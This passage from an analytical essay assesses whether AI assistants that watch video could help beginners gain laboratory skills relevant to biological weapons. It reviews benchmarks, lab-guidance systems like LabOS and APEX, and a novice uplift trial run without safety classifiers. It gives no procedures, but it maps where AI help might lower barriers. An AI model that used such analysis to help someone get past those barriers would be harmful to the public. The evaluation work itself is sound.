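Even if skill was once a strong barrier, technology may be weakening it, a process researchers call "de-skilling". Tucker describes a long-running dispute in which Chris Chyba of Princeton University and others expected automation and commercial kits to open advanced biology to people with basic training. This has partly happened, and by 2011 undergraduates and even advanced school students could use several standard genetic techniques. Revill and Jefferson take tacit knowledge seriously but accept that information technology has partly eroded it.

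When a group of amateur biologists in Manchester tried a common laboratory technique, the hardest part was getting tiny amounts of liquid into the right place, which the more practised members said had taken them weeks to learn. Jefferson and colleagues cite this as evidence that laboratory work is difficult for outsiders, but it could equally support the opposite view, because a few weeks is not long for someone planning an attack. In a more recent trial, beginners without AI also managed cell culture more often than the researchers had expected. Some skills that sound as if they take years can be learned fairly quickly, and an assistant can't add much to a skill that people pick up without it.

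The stronger case for a barrier is that a project combines many skills. Jefferson and colleagues describe students in iGEM, an annual competition in which university teams engineer biological systems. One student hoped to get laboratory experience but gave up after a few weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics and then apply them. Even with experienced staff to guide them, team members ended up doing only what they were already good at. Scientists at a 2014 workshop held by Jefferson and colleagues compared the situation to aircraft manufacture, where standard parts make building a plane more systematic but don't enable an ordinary person to build and fly one.

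Predictions of de-skilling have failed before. Tucker cites research by the historian Helen Anne Curry on plant breeding between 1925 and 1955, when promoters said that amateur gardeners would soon create new varieties with X-rays, radium and chemicals. The methods produced new roses and orchids but never became a hobby. Vogel likewise cites studies in which biotechnology innovations typically took 35 years to become useful. These are reasons to distrust confident forecasts, but they can't show that AI will spread laboratory skill just as slowly, since earlier tools did not answer questions or adapt to their users.

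Robots could make human hand skills unnecessary. Chan and colleagues describe BioMARS, in which AI models direct a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. This fits Collins's view that people can in principle make bodily skill explicit, for example by building a machine that performs the task. According to Olvera, though, experts still have to calibrate such systems for every new kind of work. The systems are far from something a beginner could buy and use unsupervised.

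### What text leaves for video

The third premise, that text conveys skill poorly, was more convincing when "text" meant a printed method, because readers couldn't ask it what went wrong as they can with a chatbot. Officials made a similar point about earlier technology in a background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. They wrote that web-based tools were helping people transfer tacit knowledge through online communities. Marris and colleagues objected that this was true only of weak tacit knowledge, which people could have written down anyway. Harvard's Belfer Center now makes the stronger claim that language models can help users to "substitute for previously tacit knowledge" that took decades to acquire.

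This disagreement is partly about how to define tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that, in Brent and McKelvey's usage, knowledge stops being tacit once someone can express it. On that definition, any useful advice from a model shows that the knowledge was never really out of reach. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts who define tacit knowledge as a collection of tips leave out the parts that no tip can replace. Text assistants probably do supply a good deal of what Collins calls relational knowledge, which reduces what video can add.

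Video still lets beginners show a problem without knowing which details to mention, but the assistant must then recognise the decisive detail and know what it means. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that novices can't tell good AI advice from bad, and says that recent experiments found critical errors in AI-generated instructions. The problem is as serious with video. A beginner whose assistant wrongly approves a step can't independently catch the mistake, and may trust the approval more because the assistant appeared to be watching.

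### Barriers outside the camera's view

Better technique removes only one obstacle, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that each stage of turning a laboratory agent into a weapon takes different expertise, and that both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents fail partway through. Someone also has to coordinate the stages and the people working on them. Most secret programmes begin with little relevant expertise, and the way they organise work to avoid detection makes learning harder.

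Governments can add to these difficulties without controlling information. Export controls force a secret programme to buy from scattered suppliers, whose equipment may not work well together. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that even the threat of an inspection can make a group stop work, move its equipment or destroy its records. An assistant might help with some of the resulting technical problems, but it can't provide the missing equipment or keep inspectors away.

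Screening orders for synthetic DNA is another barrier, but an imperfect one. According to Marris and colleagues, two groups of manufacturers drew up rival procedures for checking orders in 2008 and 2009, and in 2010 the US government issued guidance that was weaker and narrower than either. The head of one company first described the results as clear-cut, but later admitted that there was a "gray zone" of genes whose dangers nobody had precisely described. Checks on customers were less developed than checks on sequences. The rules may have changed since then, but Chan and colleagues note that screening often relies on similarity to known hazards, and AI can now design working sequences that look very different from them.

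The remaining barriers also affect who would benefit from better technique. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment, so Chan and colleagues expect them to benefit more from any help than lone actors would. Investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an insider, Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the US Department of Defense. Marris and colleagues observe that his employer's name on a DNA order would not have raised concern during screening. As a trained professional, he would also probably have gained little from help with basic laboratory technique.

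## Assistants that interpret demonstration videos

A user who asks an assistant to interpret a demonstration video could watch the video without the assistant, so everything the demonstrator shows and says belongs to the baseline.

The assistant can find a specific moment in a recording, write out the steps, translate, and answer questions. Finding moments and listing steps mostly saves time, because a viewer could scroll through a ten-minute video and take notes without help. The time saved matters more with hours of footage, or for a viewer who would otherwise give up.

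Translation can let someone follow a demonstration in a language they don't speak. A text-only assistant can translate a transcript of the speech just as well, and YouTube has offered automatically translated captions for years. An assistant's ability to see the video helps with translation only when the words are on a label or a screen.

The assistant can answer questions that the video doesn't. If a viewer asks why the demonstrator paused, or what would have gone wrong without the pause, the model answers from what it learned in training. A text assistant has the same knowledge, so video understanding helps mainly when the model can recognise something on screen that the viewer can't name, such as the tool in the demonstrator's hand.

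### What ExpVid tested

*ExpVid* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) tested this kind of recognition on real laboratory footage. Its 7,800 questions cover 390 films from the video journal JoVE, 30 from each of 13 disciplines. Language models drafted many of the questions from the narration, and about 50 annotators checked them against the footage.

The questions come in three levels. On clips of about eight seconds, a model has to identify a tool, material, quantity or action. On stretches of about 48 seconds, it has to follow the procedure, for example by putting steps in order or spotting a missing one. On whole films of about eight minutes, it has to fill in blanks about what the experiment found and why that matters.

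Xu and colleagues tested 20 models on small still frames without sound. For comparison, they recruited 15 undergraduates with no specialist training in biomedicine. They also tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the two shorter levels with only the written question and no frames. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for "steps shown", which scores the overlap between the model's list of steps and the correct list.

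| Task | Guessing | Students, with video | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no video | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with video | GPT-5, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 25 | 17.5 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 51.6 |
| Material | 25 | 15.9 | 33.0 | 50.1 | 37.8 |
| Quantity | 25 | 61.3 | 52.4 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| Action | 25 | 55.5 | 63.4 | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| Order of steps | 25 | 69.8 | 79.6 | 86.0 | 85.1 |
| Steps shown | – | 31.2 | 12.5 | 50.5 | 66.9 |
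| Missing step | 19.3 | 45.6 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 26.8 |
| Next step | 2.2 | 21.8 | 5.8 | 40.2 | 51.8 |

GPT-5 averaged 57.5 across the four procedural tasks, and the students averaged 42.1. GPT-5 scored 56.4 on questions about whole films, which the students said they couldn't answer without specialist training.

The students are a weak baseline for the tasks on tools and materials. They scored below chance on these four-option questions, so the wrong options must have misled them, and beating them there doesn't show much. A motivated viewer who looked up unfamiliar terms would probably do better.

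The models did worst at noticing a missing step. They watched a clip with one step cut out and had to say which item on the written list had not happened. GPT-5 was right 26.8% of the time, not far above guessing, and no model exceeded 27.2%. The students scored 45.6% despite knowing less science.

One reason may be that models rely on what usually happens. Xu and colleagues examined questions about step order that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right when it answered directly and wrong when it reasoned at length. When it reasoned, it tended to infer the most logical order instead of following the one on screen. This does little harm with a standard procedure, where the logical order is usually correct. But the model would miss details that only a film can reveal, such as the extra 30 seconds that Transfyr's recordings captured in a skilled technician's work.

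### How much came from the pictures

Gemini 2.5 Flash put steps in the right order 79.6% of the time without the video and 86.0% of the time with it. Anyone with general knowledge can work out the order of many procedures, such as boiling pasta before draining it. The model also beat the students who had watched the clips, both on this task and on the average for the short clips (39.6 against 37.6). A model can therefore outscore people on a video test without being able to interpret video.

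The pictures made a much larger difference on other tasks, raising the score for listing the steps shown by 38 points and the score for identifying the next step by 34. But these questions are about the clip, so a model without it was bound to do badly. For the next-step task, the model also received a list of the steps in the whole experiment, often 40 or more. The list is in order in the published examples, so the task is close to finding one's place in written instructions. Someone following the procedure with that list could read the next step there.

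The gains on tools and materials are more relevant to a viewer who doesn't know what things are called. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the tool correctly 52.7% of the time with video, up from 21.4% without it. The video helps, but an assistant that is wrong about nearly half the tools could also badly mislead a beginner.

None of these figures measures uplift. Even without frames, the model had written steps in the question to work with, and nobody in the study tried to perform an experiment. A fair trial of uplift would compare the video assistant with one that read only the film's transcript, and for JoVE films the transcript-only assistant would be a strong competitor. *SciVideoBench* (2025), another test built on the journal's films, used 241 of them partly because each comes with synchronised narration and a peer-reviewed paper. A model that can process images would be most useful for films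 with no commentary and no written version.

Choosing a model for privacy also means accepting lower quality. The best open-weight model on the procedural tasks, InternVL3-78B, averaged 41.9, about the same as the students. Models with seven to nine billion parameters, a size that suits a home computer, scored between about 15 and 34.

### Scores since 2025

All of the dated ExpVid models came out between January and September 2025. Current models would almost certainly do better, but as of May 2026 the benchmark's project page, OpenGVLab's *ExpVid*, still listed only models from 2025.

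On *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a general test of video understanding, Gemini 3 Pro answered 56.8% of questions correctly without subtitles, against 44.7% for GPT-5. Part of that gap may be due to Gemini receiving one frame per second and GPT-5 only 50 frames per video. Subtitles raised the scores to 66.1% and 55.6%. GPT-5 with subtitles did nearly as well as Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did without them, which suggests that a transcript can improve scores about as much as a generation of progress in vision.

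Noticing errors seems to have remained difficult for models. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026) used first-person recordings of everyday tasks such as assembly and cooking, in which people sometimes made mistakes. Humans were clearly better overall than the tested models at identifying the mistakes, and were more often right when they reported one. The models included small ones such as Qwen3-VL-8B, so the result doesn't show how well the best systems of late 2026 would do.

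### From recordings to written protocols

Several research groups have built systems that turn video of laboratory work into written accounts. This is the most developed form of step extraction, and it is meant to preserve what experienced staff know before they leave.

*Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes a system for proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. A researcher records a procedure while explaining it aloud, and Gemini 2.5 turns the recording into a formatted protocol within minutes. Human raters scored the generated protocols for ten procedures against the laboratory's own, giving an average of 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, accuracy, order, safety and format.

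The score is good, but an expert spoke throughout, and the laboratory gave the system examples and background knowledge. Skowronek and colleagues did not report how well the model would have done with sound alone, so we don't know how much the pictures contributed. A demonstrator who was uncooperative, or who kept quiet about the important part, would give the system less information.

The same group tested whether the system could compare a recording with an existing protocol. A scientist made 70 deliberate mistakes across 28 experiments, and the system found 74% of them. It caught 91% of omitted steps but only 53% of errors in how a step was carried out and 38% of changes in order. The figure for omitted steps is far higher than the ExpVid scores for missing steps, but the two are hard to compare because ExpVid allowed one answer per question, while this system could raise any number of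 warnings. Only 41% of its warnings were correct, with roughly 75 false alarms for 52 mistakes found, so a beginner would struggle to tell which to ignore. Many of the false alarms came from actions too quick for a sampling rate of one frame per second.

In *CREOLab*, Goto and Hasebe (2026) tested how well models could interpret demonstrations without sound. They filmed people using laboratory tools in improvised ways, such as rolling weighing paper into a funnel, and asked models to write down the steps. They then refilmed each scene with up to four irrelevant objects on the bench. Each description started with 100 points and lost some for each omission, invention or wrong term. As objects were added, GPT-5's score fell from 73.7 to 62.1. In one scene it described steps using a laboratory balance that was on the bench but not used. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 80.5 to 77.8, which could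 be due to chance.

So a newer model could describe short, silent and unusual actions fairly well, and was less easily distracted. But the comparison between models is rough because each model graded its own descriptions. The clips also averaged 23 seconds and contained only a few steps, so mistakes had little chance to build up as they would over a long procedure.

Other systems add explanation to the written steps. *ExpStar* (2025), a model built with more than 7,000 examples, generates the running commentary a teacher gives during an experiment. In *Bridging the Experimental Last Mile*, Miura, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) turned students' first-person recordings of X-ray diffraction, a way of studying crystals, into a manual that an assistant could consult. The manual included physical techniques and sounds that confirm a step has worked, which ordinary manuals may leave out. Experts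 rated the assistant's advice 3.25 out of 4 for usefulness and 4 out of 4 for safety. The assistant declined to answer students' questions that went beyond the manual.

These systems make some relational knowledge easier to pass on, but in each case the people with the knowledge chose to record it, or at least worked in the laboratory where the recording took place. An outsider with a published film gets only what the camera happened to record. Models also cannot yet reliably generate the missing demonstration. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *LabInstruct* that generated laboratory videos often looked plausible but showed the procedure incorrectly, and the best of eight models scored 46.3 out of 100.

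### Learning from film and from text

People often learn physical skills better from film than from text. In a randomised trial with 223 nursing students, *Effectiveness of an educational video as an instrument to refresh and reinforce* found that those who watched a video of a technique scored 42.95 on performance, against 36.76 for those who read about it. The highest score was 53. The students were refreshing a technique, so the trial is weaker evidence about beginners.

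A 2026 review, *The role of digital teaching methods in supporting practical skills training*, includes a similar comparison for newborn resuscitation. Trainees who prepared with short narrated films performed the procedure better than those who prepared with slides of text and pictures, although both groups then practised by hand. The review also covers a suturing study in which learners liked a first-person view, but it brought no improvement over another camera angle.

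These results measure how much a demonstration video helps a learner, so they are not evidence that video assistants are dangerous. A person who asks an assistant about a video already has the benefit of the video itself. If anything, a good video leaves the assistant less to add. *Basic microsurgical skills can be taught to novices with video material only* reports that surgical novices who learned basic stitching from video did as well as those with a hands-on tutor. The video lasted 18 minutes and the training session eight hours, so most of the learning time was spent on practice.

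However, teachers made those films to teach. An assistant might add more to a poor film, in which the demonstrator explains nothing and skips whatever seems obvious. No trial covered here has tested this by comparing good and bad films with and without an assistant.

People learn much less from watching a demonstration if they don't also practice. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people on skills such as throwing darts and doing the moonwalk. The more often people watched, the more confident they became, but their performance did not improve. They learned what the steps were without learning how it felt to perform them. An assistant that explains a demonstration mostly adds to knowledge of the steps, which viewers already get from watching.

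Confidence could still affect risk. *Watching Others Makes People Overconfident in their Own Abilities*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports Kardas's warning that watching might lead people to attempt skills they aren't ready for. A clear explanation from an assistant could strengthen that effect. This might lead to more harmful attempts, but also to more accidents and more chances for the police to notice.

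### Weapons, explosives and drugs

Outside biology, the main public controls apply to the videos themselves. YouTube forbids videos that teach people to make bombs or hard drugs, and in March 2018 it extended its firearms rules to cover instructions for making guns, ammunition and certain accessories. It regularly publishes counts of the videos it removes, but the category "harmful or dangerous" also includes risky stunts and pranks, so the totals don't measure how much weapons instruction was on the site.

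Removing a video also prevents assistants that work from public links from opening it. Someone who has kept a copy can still get an interpretation if the assistant's safeguards allow it.

In the best-known attacks involving chatbots, the attackers used them to ask questions. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. US prosecutors said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Neither case depended on a model's interpretation of video. Anders Breivik's 2011 attack came long before video assistants existed. All three attacks came before free video assistants were widely used, so we can't tell from them whether later attackers will find such assistants helpful.

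## Assistants that watch and correct laboratory technique

To critique technique, an assistant needs footage of the user, because it has to find what that person did wrong. Existing recordings cannot show this. Without an assistant, the user would have to ask a teacher or colleague, or work backwards from a failed result.

A text assistant can help someone trace a problem to its cause only after the person has noticed and described it, and learners often don't ask for help when they need it. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) describes an AI tutor that could see learners' written work and comment without being asked. Its unprompted messages accounted for the extra help with finding errors, because learners rarely asked it to diagnose one. The tutor sent no message after 96% of its checks and about four messages per learner overall, which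 recipients found supportive. Unlike handwriting, which stays on the page, a hand movement at a laboratory bench may leave no visible trace.

### Four ways to fail

A useful correction requires the assistant to get four things right. The table gives an everyday failure for each.

| What the assistant has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Recognise the step | It tells a person to move on while they are still spreading the peanut butter |
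| Compare it with what was intended | It doesn't notice that the ham is missing from a ham sandwich |
| Judge whether the difference matters | It warns a cook who adds the pepper before the salt |
| Say so in time | It mentions the missing ham after lunch |

An assistant that got each of these right 80% of the time, independently, would handle only 41% of mistakes correctly.

In a test of *Pro²Assist* (2026), a system that guides people through everyday tasks, a participant was still scooping peanut butter when the assistant "said the step was done and to move on". The difficulty is partly the camera's view. Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, point out that in first-person footage the hands often hide a mistake, which then shows only as a small change in the object. *IndEgo* (2025), which presents a collection of industrial tasks with deliberate and accidental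 mistakes, found that a second camera with an outside view adds context when the wearer's own view is limited.

Models struggle to compare a video with a written procedure even when they are told which step to check. In *EgoErrorVQA*, models received the procedure and a clip of one step, and had to identify whether the step contained an error and, if so, what kind. The best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 score of 20.8 out of 100, against 73.1 for people. F1 combines the share of real errors that a system catches with the share of its warnings that are right. Many models were biased toward one answer. One small model flagged 97% of the faulty steps but accepted only 6% of the correct ones, while another caught almost none of the errors and accepted 94% of the correct steps. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025.

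Omitted steps were especially hard to detect, and no model in *EgoErrorVQA* identified more than 29% of them. In ExpVid, too, models were barely better than guessing at spotting a missing step. Live correction is harder still, because a forgotten step looks the same as one the user hasn't reached yet. The assistant can be sure that a step was missed only when the user starts a later one, and by then it may be too late to go back.

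### Which differences matter

People rarely follow instructions exactly, and most deviations are harmless. Loginova and Keller count a deviation as a mistake only if, left uncorrected, it would change the outcome, spoil a later step or leave something in the wrong state. For example, fitting a bicycle wheel crookedly into the fork is a mistake. When their annotators applied this definition to 25 videos from each of four well-known collections, only 51% to 74% of the labelled "mistakes" met it.

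Loginova and Keller's finding makes most of the scores in this field harder to interpret. CaptainCook4D, the cooking collection with the highest share of real mistakes, supplied footage for several other tests, and about a quarter of its labelled mistakes were harmless in the audit. A model would lose marks for sensibly ignoring those, while one that reported every deviation would score well but be exhausting to work with.

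Judging how a change will affect a laboratory procedure is hard for a model even when no video is involved. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) collected 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures and asked language models, in writing, to make suitable changes themselves. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% of the available marks, and eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Adapting a procedure is different from spotting a mistake, but both require knowing how one step affects the next, which better vision wouldn't provide.

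### Speaking in time

An assistant that checks every few seconds has many chances to interrupt for no reason. In *Speak When You See It*, Chen (2026) studied two tests in which a model watches someone cook or do another practical task and must report every five seconds whether the step is complete and, if not, whether something has gone wrong. On one test, a timer that did not use the video and raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step scored an F1 of 0.373 on mistakes, compared with 0.27 for the best published model. The timer did well partly because annotators tended to mark mistakes near the ends of steps. It was useless as an assistant because it did not confirm any correct steps in time.

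The same weakness affects Liu, Chen and colleagues' *GuideMe* (2026), a larger test with 2,458 videos of cooking, fitness and other activities. On its measures of when to speak, an assistant that never spoke would have matched or beaten 11 of the 13 main results. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect mistakes, unless the researchers also report the score of a rule that ignores the video.

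False alarms were the main problem for Qwen3.8-Max, the newest large model Chen tested. It interrupted more than half of the correct steps in the cooking test. Chen then trained a much smaller model on 209 cooking videos, using pairs of moments that could not be distinguished by timing alone. These pairs cut false alarms from 18% of checks to 7%. But a one-minute step contains 12 checks, so if false alarms were independent, a 7% rate would still produce at least one false alarm in 58% of such steps. The model correctly distinguished finished steps from unfinished ones in at least 90% of matched pairs, but mistakes from correct work in about 76%.

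The best live models respond quickly to mistakes, but what they say is often wrong. *DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested 11 models on 164 recordings of practical tasks, instructing them to step in when something went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 responded within the allowed time in every case, on average about half a second after the mistake became visible, but only 65.3% of its responses were correct in content. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live responded in time in 89.6% of cases, and 59.6% of its responses were correct. No open model was correct more than 27.2% of the time. The timing figures count only the moments when a model should have spoken, so they don't show how often it interrupted correct work.

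Other 2026 tests found longer delays. Responses in *ProactEgoMem* (2026) were off by about two seconds on average, and usually late. In one driving video from *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna warned about the car in front 21 seconds after it should have. A two-second delay is too long when someone is about to pour from the wrong jug, though it hardly matters in a slow process such as bread rising.

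### LabOS and LabSuperVision

The best-known attempt to build an assistant that corrects laboratory technique is LabOS, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other institutions developed with the chip company NVIDIA. The user wears glasses with a camera and a display. An AI model compares the footage with the written procedure, shows the next step and warns of deviations, such as a break in sterile technique. *LabOS* (Cong, Smerkous and colleagues, 2025) describes the goals as making experiments easier to repeat and helping experienced scientists pass on their skills.

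LabSuperVision tests whether existing models can follow laboratory work on video and find errors in it. Seven researchers recorded more than 200 sessions of real laboratory work, most of them two to ten minutes long. Five experts marked the steps and errors, and each session came with a correct written procedure for comparison. The models had to either write out the procedure shown in a video (protocol alignment) or identify its errors. Experts scored the answers from 0 to 5, and GPT-5 scored them separately.

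Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on protocol alignment, scoring 2.86 out of 5. Leading general models such as Gemini and GPT-4o scored only about 2 on finding errors. The models were therefore better at describing what happened than at identifying what was wrong, which is the skill that matters for correction. These models are now more than a year old.

Cong and colleagues then trained their own model on laboratory videos, and its largest version exceeded 90% accuracy at detecting errors in examples kept out of its training. The score of 2 out of 5 can't be converted to 40% and compared with this figure, because it is an expert's opinion of the quality of a written answer, which can be partly right, while accuracy is the share of answers that are right.

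Accuracy also depends on how common errors are. Suppose a person performs 100 steps and gets ten wrong. An assistant that approves every step is 90% accurate but useless, because it catches none of the mistakes. An assistant that correctly judges 90% of the good steps and 90% of the bad ones is also 90% accurate, and it catches nine of the ten mistakes. It also raises nine false alarms, so only half of its warnings are right.

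The held-out data also came from the same three collections as the training videos, including the team's own recordings, so the result doesn't show how the model would cope with a different laboratory, camera or procedure. The model did beat GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on these data, which is good evidence that specialised training helps.

LabOS is also limited by its speed. In live use, it queried its model every five to ten seconds, which is fast enough to notice that someone is about to cut an incubation short, but a quick slip of the hand would be over before the warning appeared.

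### Did beginners match experts after a week?

According to Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts*, junior scientists with one week of LabOS training got results "virtually indistinguishable" from those of experts when increasing the amount of a certain protein in cells.

The judge was Le Cong, the Stanford bioengineer who co-leads the project. "I couldn't tell the difference as a professor," Cong told the magazine. Neither the article nor the LabOS paper gives the number of junior scientists who took part, describes a group that trained for a week without the system, or indicates that Cong judged the results without knowing whose they were. In the paper, Cong and colleagues say only that the junior scientists achieved "over 80% efficiency".

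Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much LabOS contributed. Junior scientists already have some training, and a week of practice with written instructions and a helpful colleague might have been enough for this task. The glasses also showed them guidance drawn from recordings of experts doing the same experiment, so any benefit from LabOS could have come from good demonstrations instead of correction. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist who wasn't involved, called the work promising but told Scientific American that the field needs shared standards and validation.

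### A cleanroom trial with a comparison group

A Harvard team made a better comparison in microfabrication, the making of tiny devices on silicon wafers, which is done in a dust-free room. Its system, APEX, uses a headset that tracks the procedure and shows the wearer instructions and warnings. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared experts, beginners with APEX and beginners with only the equipment manual.

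The beginners with manuals often hesitated, did things in the wrong order or failed to finish. Those with APEX worked about as fast as an experienced user, and when coating a wafer with a thin film, they got the thickness right on the first attempt. The thickness result is stronger evidence than a professor's impression because it can be checked against a target range. But Lin and colleagues don't say how many people took part in their account of the comparison, and two of them carried out all the experiments.

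A manual is also a weak comparison for the headset. Headset users got step-by-step instructions, live correction and material drawn from expert recordings, while the group with the manual got none of these. A third group with a text assistant would have shown how much of the benefit required a camera. Judging by how the beginners with manuals failed, a good checklist might have prevented some of their mistakes.

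APEX also detected errors with 96% average accuracy, but only for four kinds of error that the team had chosen in one process: entering the wrong settings, opening a chamber too early, starting before the setup was complete and stopping too soon. A camera can pick up all of these from a machine's display or the order of events. None depends on how steadily someone holds a tool, so the result is only weak evidence about correcting manual skill.

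### LabOPBench

Noticing that something looks odd is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to do about it. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can say what state an experiment is in, what probably caused it and what to do next. Twenty-two people with laboratory experience wrote its 756 questions from real records in organic chemistry and materials science. Each question combines evidence, such as a photograph of a sample or an instrument reading, with an account of the experiment so far.

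Eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. Li and colleagues also tested five undergraduates and five people at PhD level on a subset of 100 questions.

| Who answered the 100 questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% |
| PhD participants | 45.9% |

Seven of the eight models beat the undergraduates' average. The best model scored 2.2 points below the PhD participants, but with five people in each group, that gap could easily be chance, and newer models may have closed it already. In the case of a beginner working alone, the comparison with undergraduates is more worrying, because the model's advice would on average be better than the beginner's own judgement, though still often wrong. The most common faults in the three best models were misreading the evidence and recommending something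 that the evidence contradicted.

The models did depend on the pictures, since their average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3% when the researchers swapped in images from other questions. This drop probably overstates what images add, because a wrong picture can mislead a model that would have done better with none. A fairer comparison would be with a user's written description of the sample, which the test didn't include. The test also used still images, so it measures advice about the state of an experiment, not about the user's hand movements.

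### What a human coach can do through a camera

A useful benchmark for these systems is a person watching the same video. For *Ego-EXTRA*, Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 hours of video in which 33 trainees wore camera glasses while doing tasks they had never done before, such as replacing a bicycle's brake pads or baking a tart. Four experts took turns watching the trainee's view on a laptop in another room and coaching the trainee by voice.

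The experts carried out all four parts of a correction through the camera. When a trainee asked whether a white sauce could be left alone, the expert said to keep stirring. In another session, a flame went out, and the expert explained that it was a different burner and nothing was wrong. Coaching also took a lot of talking. When the experts could speak freely, the pair exchanged about nine remarks a minute, and the expert spoke 82% of the words. Even when the experts were supposed to wait for questions or serious mistakes, the pair exchanged about six remarks a minute.

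So a coach who can't touch anything can still be useful, at least for bicycles and baking. But all the trainees had a coach, so the recordings don't show how much the coaching helped.

Ragusa and colleagues turned the trainees' questions into a multiple-choice test. People answered 89.7% of a sample correctly, the best video model scored 33.1%, and guessing would have given 20%. The models were small and are now old, but their scores help show how much video adds. The best model answered 29.3% correctly with only a transcript of the preceding conversation, 33.1% with only video, and 36.2% with both. Adding video to the transcript therefore raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. Video might add more for a lone user, who would have no expert conversation to transcribe.

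Anyone with a willing expert can get this kind of coaching over an ordinary video call, though few people planning harm have one.

### What follows for misuse

These studies make it plausible that an assistant with a camera can help an inexperienced person through a practical procedure. Legitimate and harmful work both require basic skills such as measuring, keeping things sterile and following a sequence, which is why Los Alamos chose harmless tasks as stand-ins. If an assistant helps people learn these skills faster, some of the benefit would carry over to harmful work.

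The LabOS and APEX tests don't establish that an assistant would get someone through a harmful project. Everyone in them worked in an equipped laboratory, with the right materials and a procedure that experts already knew to be correct. LabOS also had recordings of experts doing the same experiment. A person working in secret might have none of these. An assistant can only compare the user's work with whatever it treats as correct, so if the procedure were faulty, its corrections would lead the user to repeat the fault.

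The evidence that these assistants catch mistakes is strongest for mistakes that are easy to see, such as a wrong setting or steps in the wrong order. If contamination shows up only when the experiment fails days later, the user would be describing a bad result to the assistant, and a text-only assistant would be nearly as useful as one that watches video.

The participants in these tests most resemble junior scientists with access to a laboratory. Such scientists are a realistic concern, because investigators blamed an insider for the 2001 anthrax letters, but they can also ask colleagues, so the assistant helps them less. A beginner at home has more to gain from correction because nobody else will provide it, but none of these studies tested such a person.

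Keeping the best systems behind a company's safeguards may not restrict this help for long. Scientific American describes LabOS as an open-source platform, and Chen's small model outperformed far larger ones after training on relatively few videos. But it trained on recordings of people cooking from known recipes, with their mistakes already labelled. Such recordings are easy to collect for cooking, but someone with enough of them to train an assistant on a secret procedure would already have access to people who could carry it out.

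## Laboratory trials with beginners

The largest trial of AI help for laboratory beginners took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between the two groups in how many people completed the main tasks.

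No group in the trial had a video assistant, so the results can't show what a camera adds to a text-only one. But the researchers recorded which resources people relied on and where they got stuck, which gives some idea of where a camera might have helped.

### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They attended for four hours a day, five days a week. After a warm-up exercise in measuring tiny volumes of liquid, they worked on three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. In a fifth task, they measured genetic material in a sample.

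The team provided a fully equipped laboratory but no methods. Participants had to work out what to do and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The team blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask an expert for help. This fits a threat model in which a beginner works alone, but such a person would also have to obtain the materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial did not test.

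People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, including several at once. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could do without those filters. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The scientists who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

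### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
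| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

The risk ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI having cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than 2.5. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the outcome. With one more success in the AI group and one fewer in the other group, the ratio would have been 1.23.

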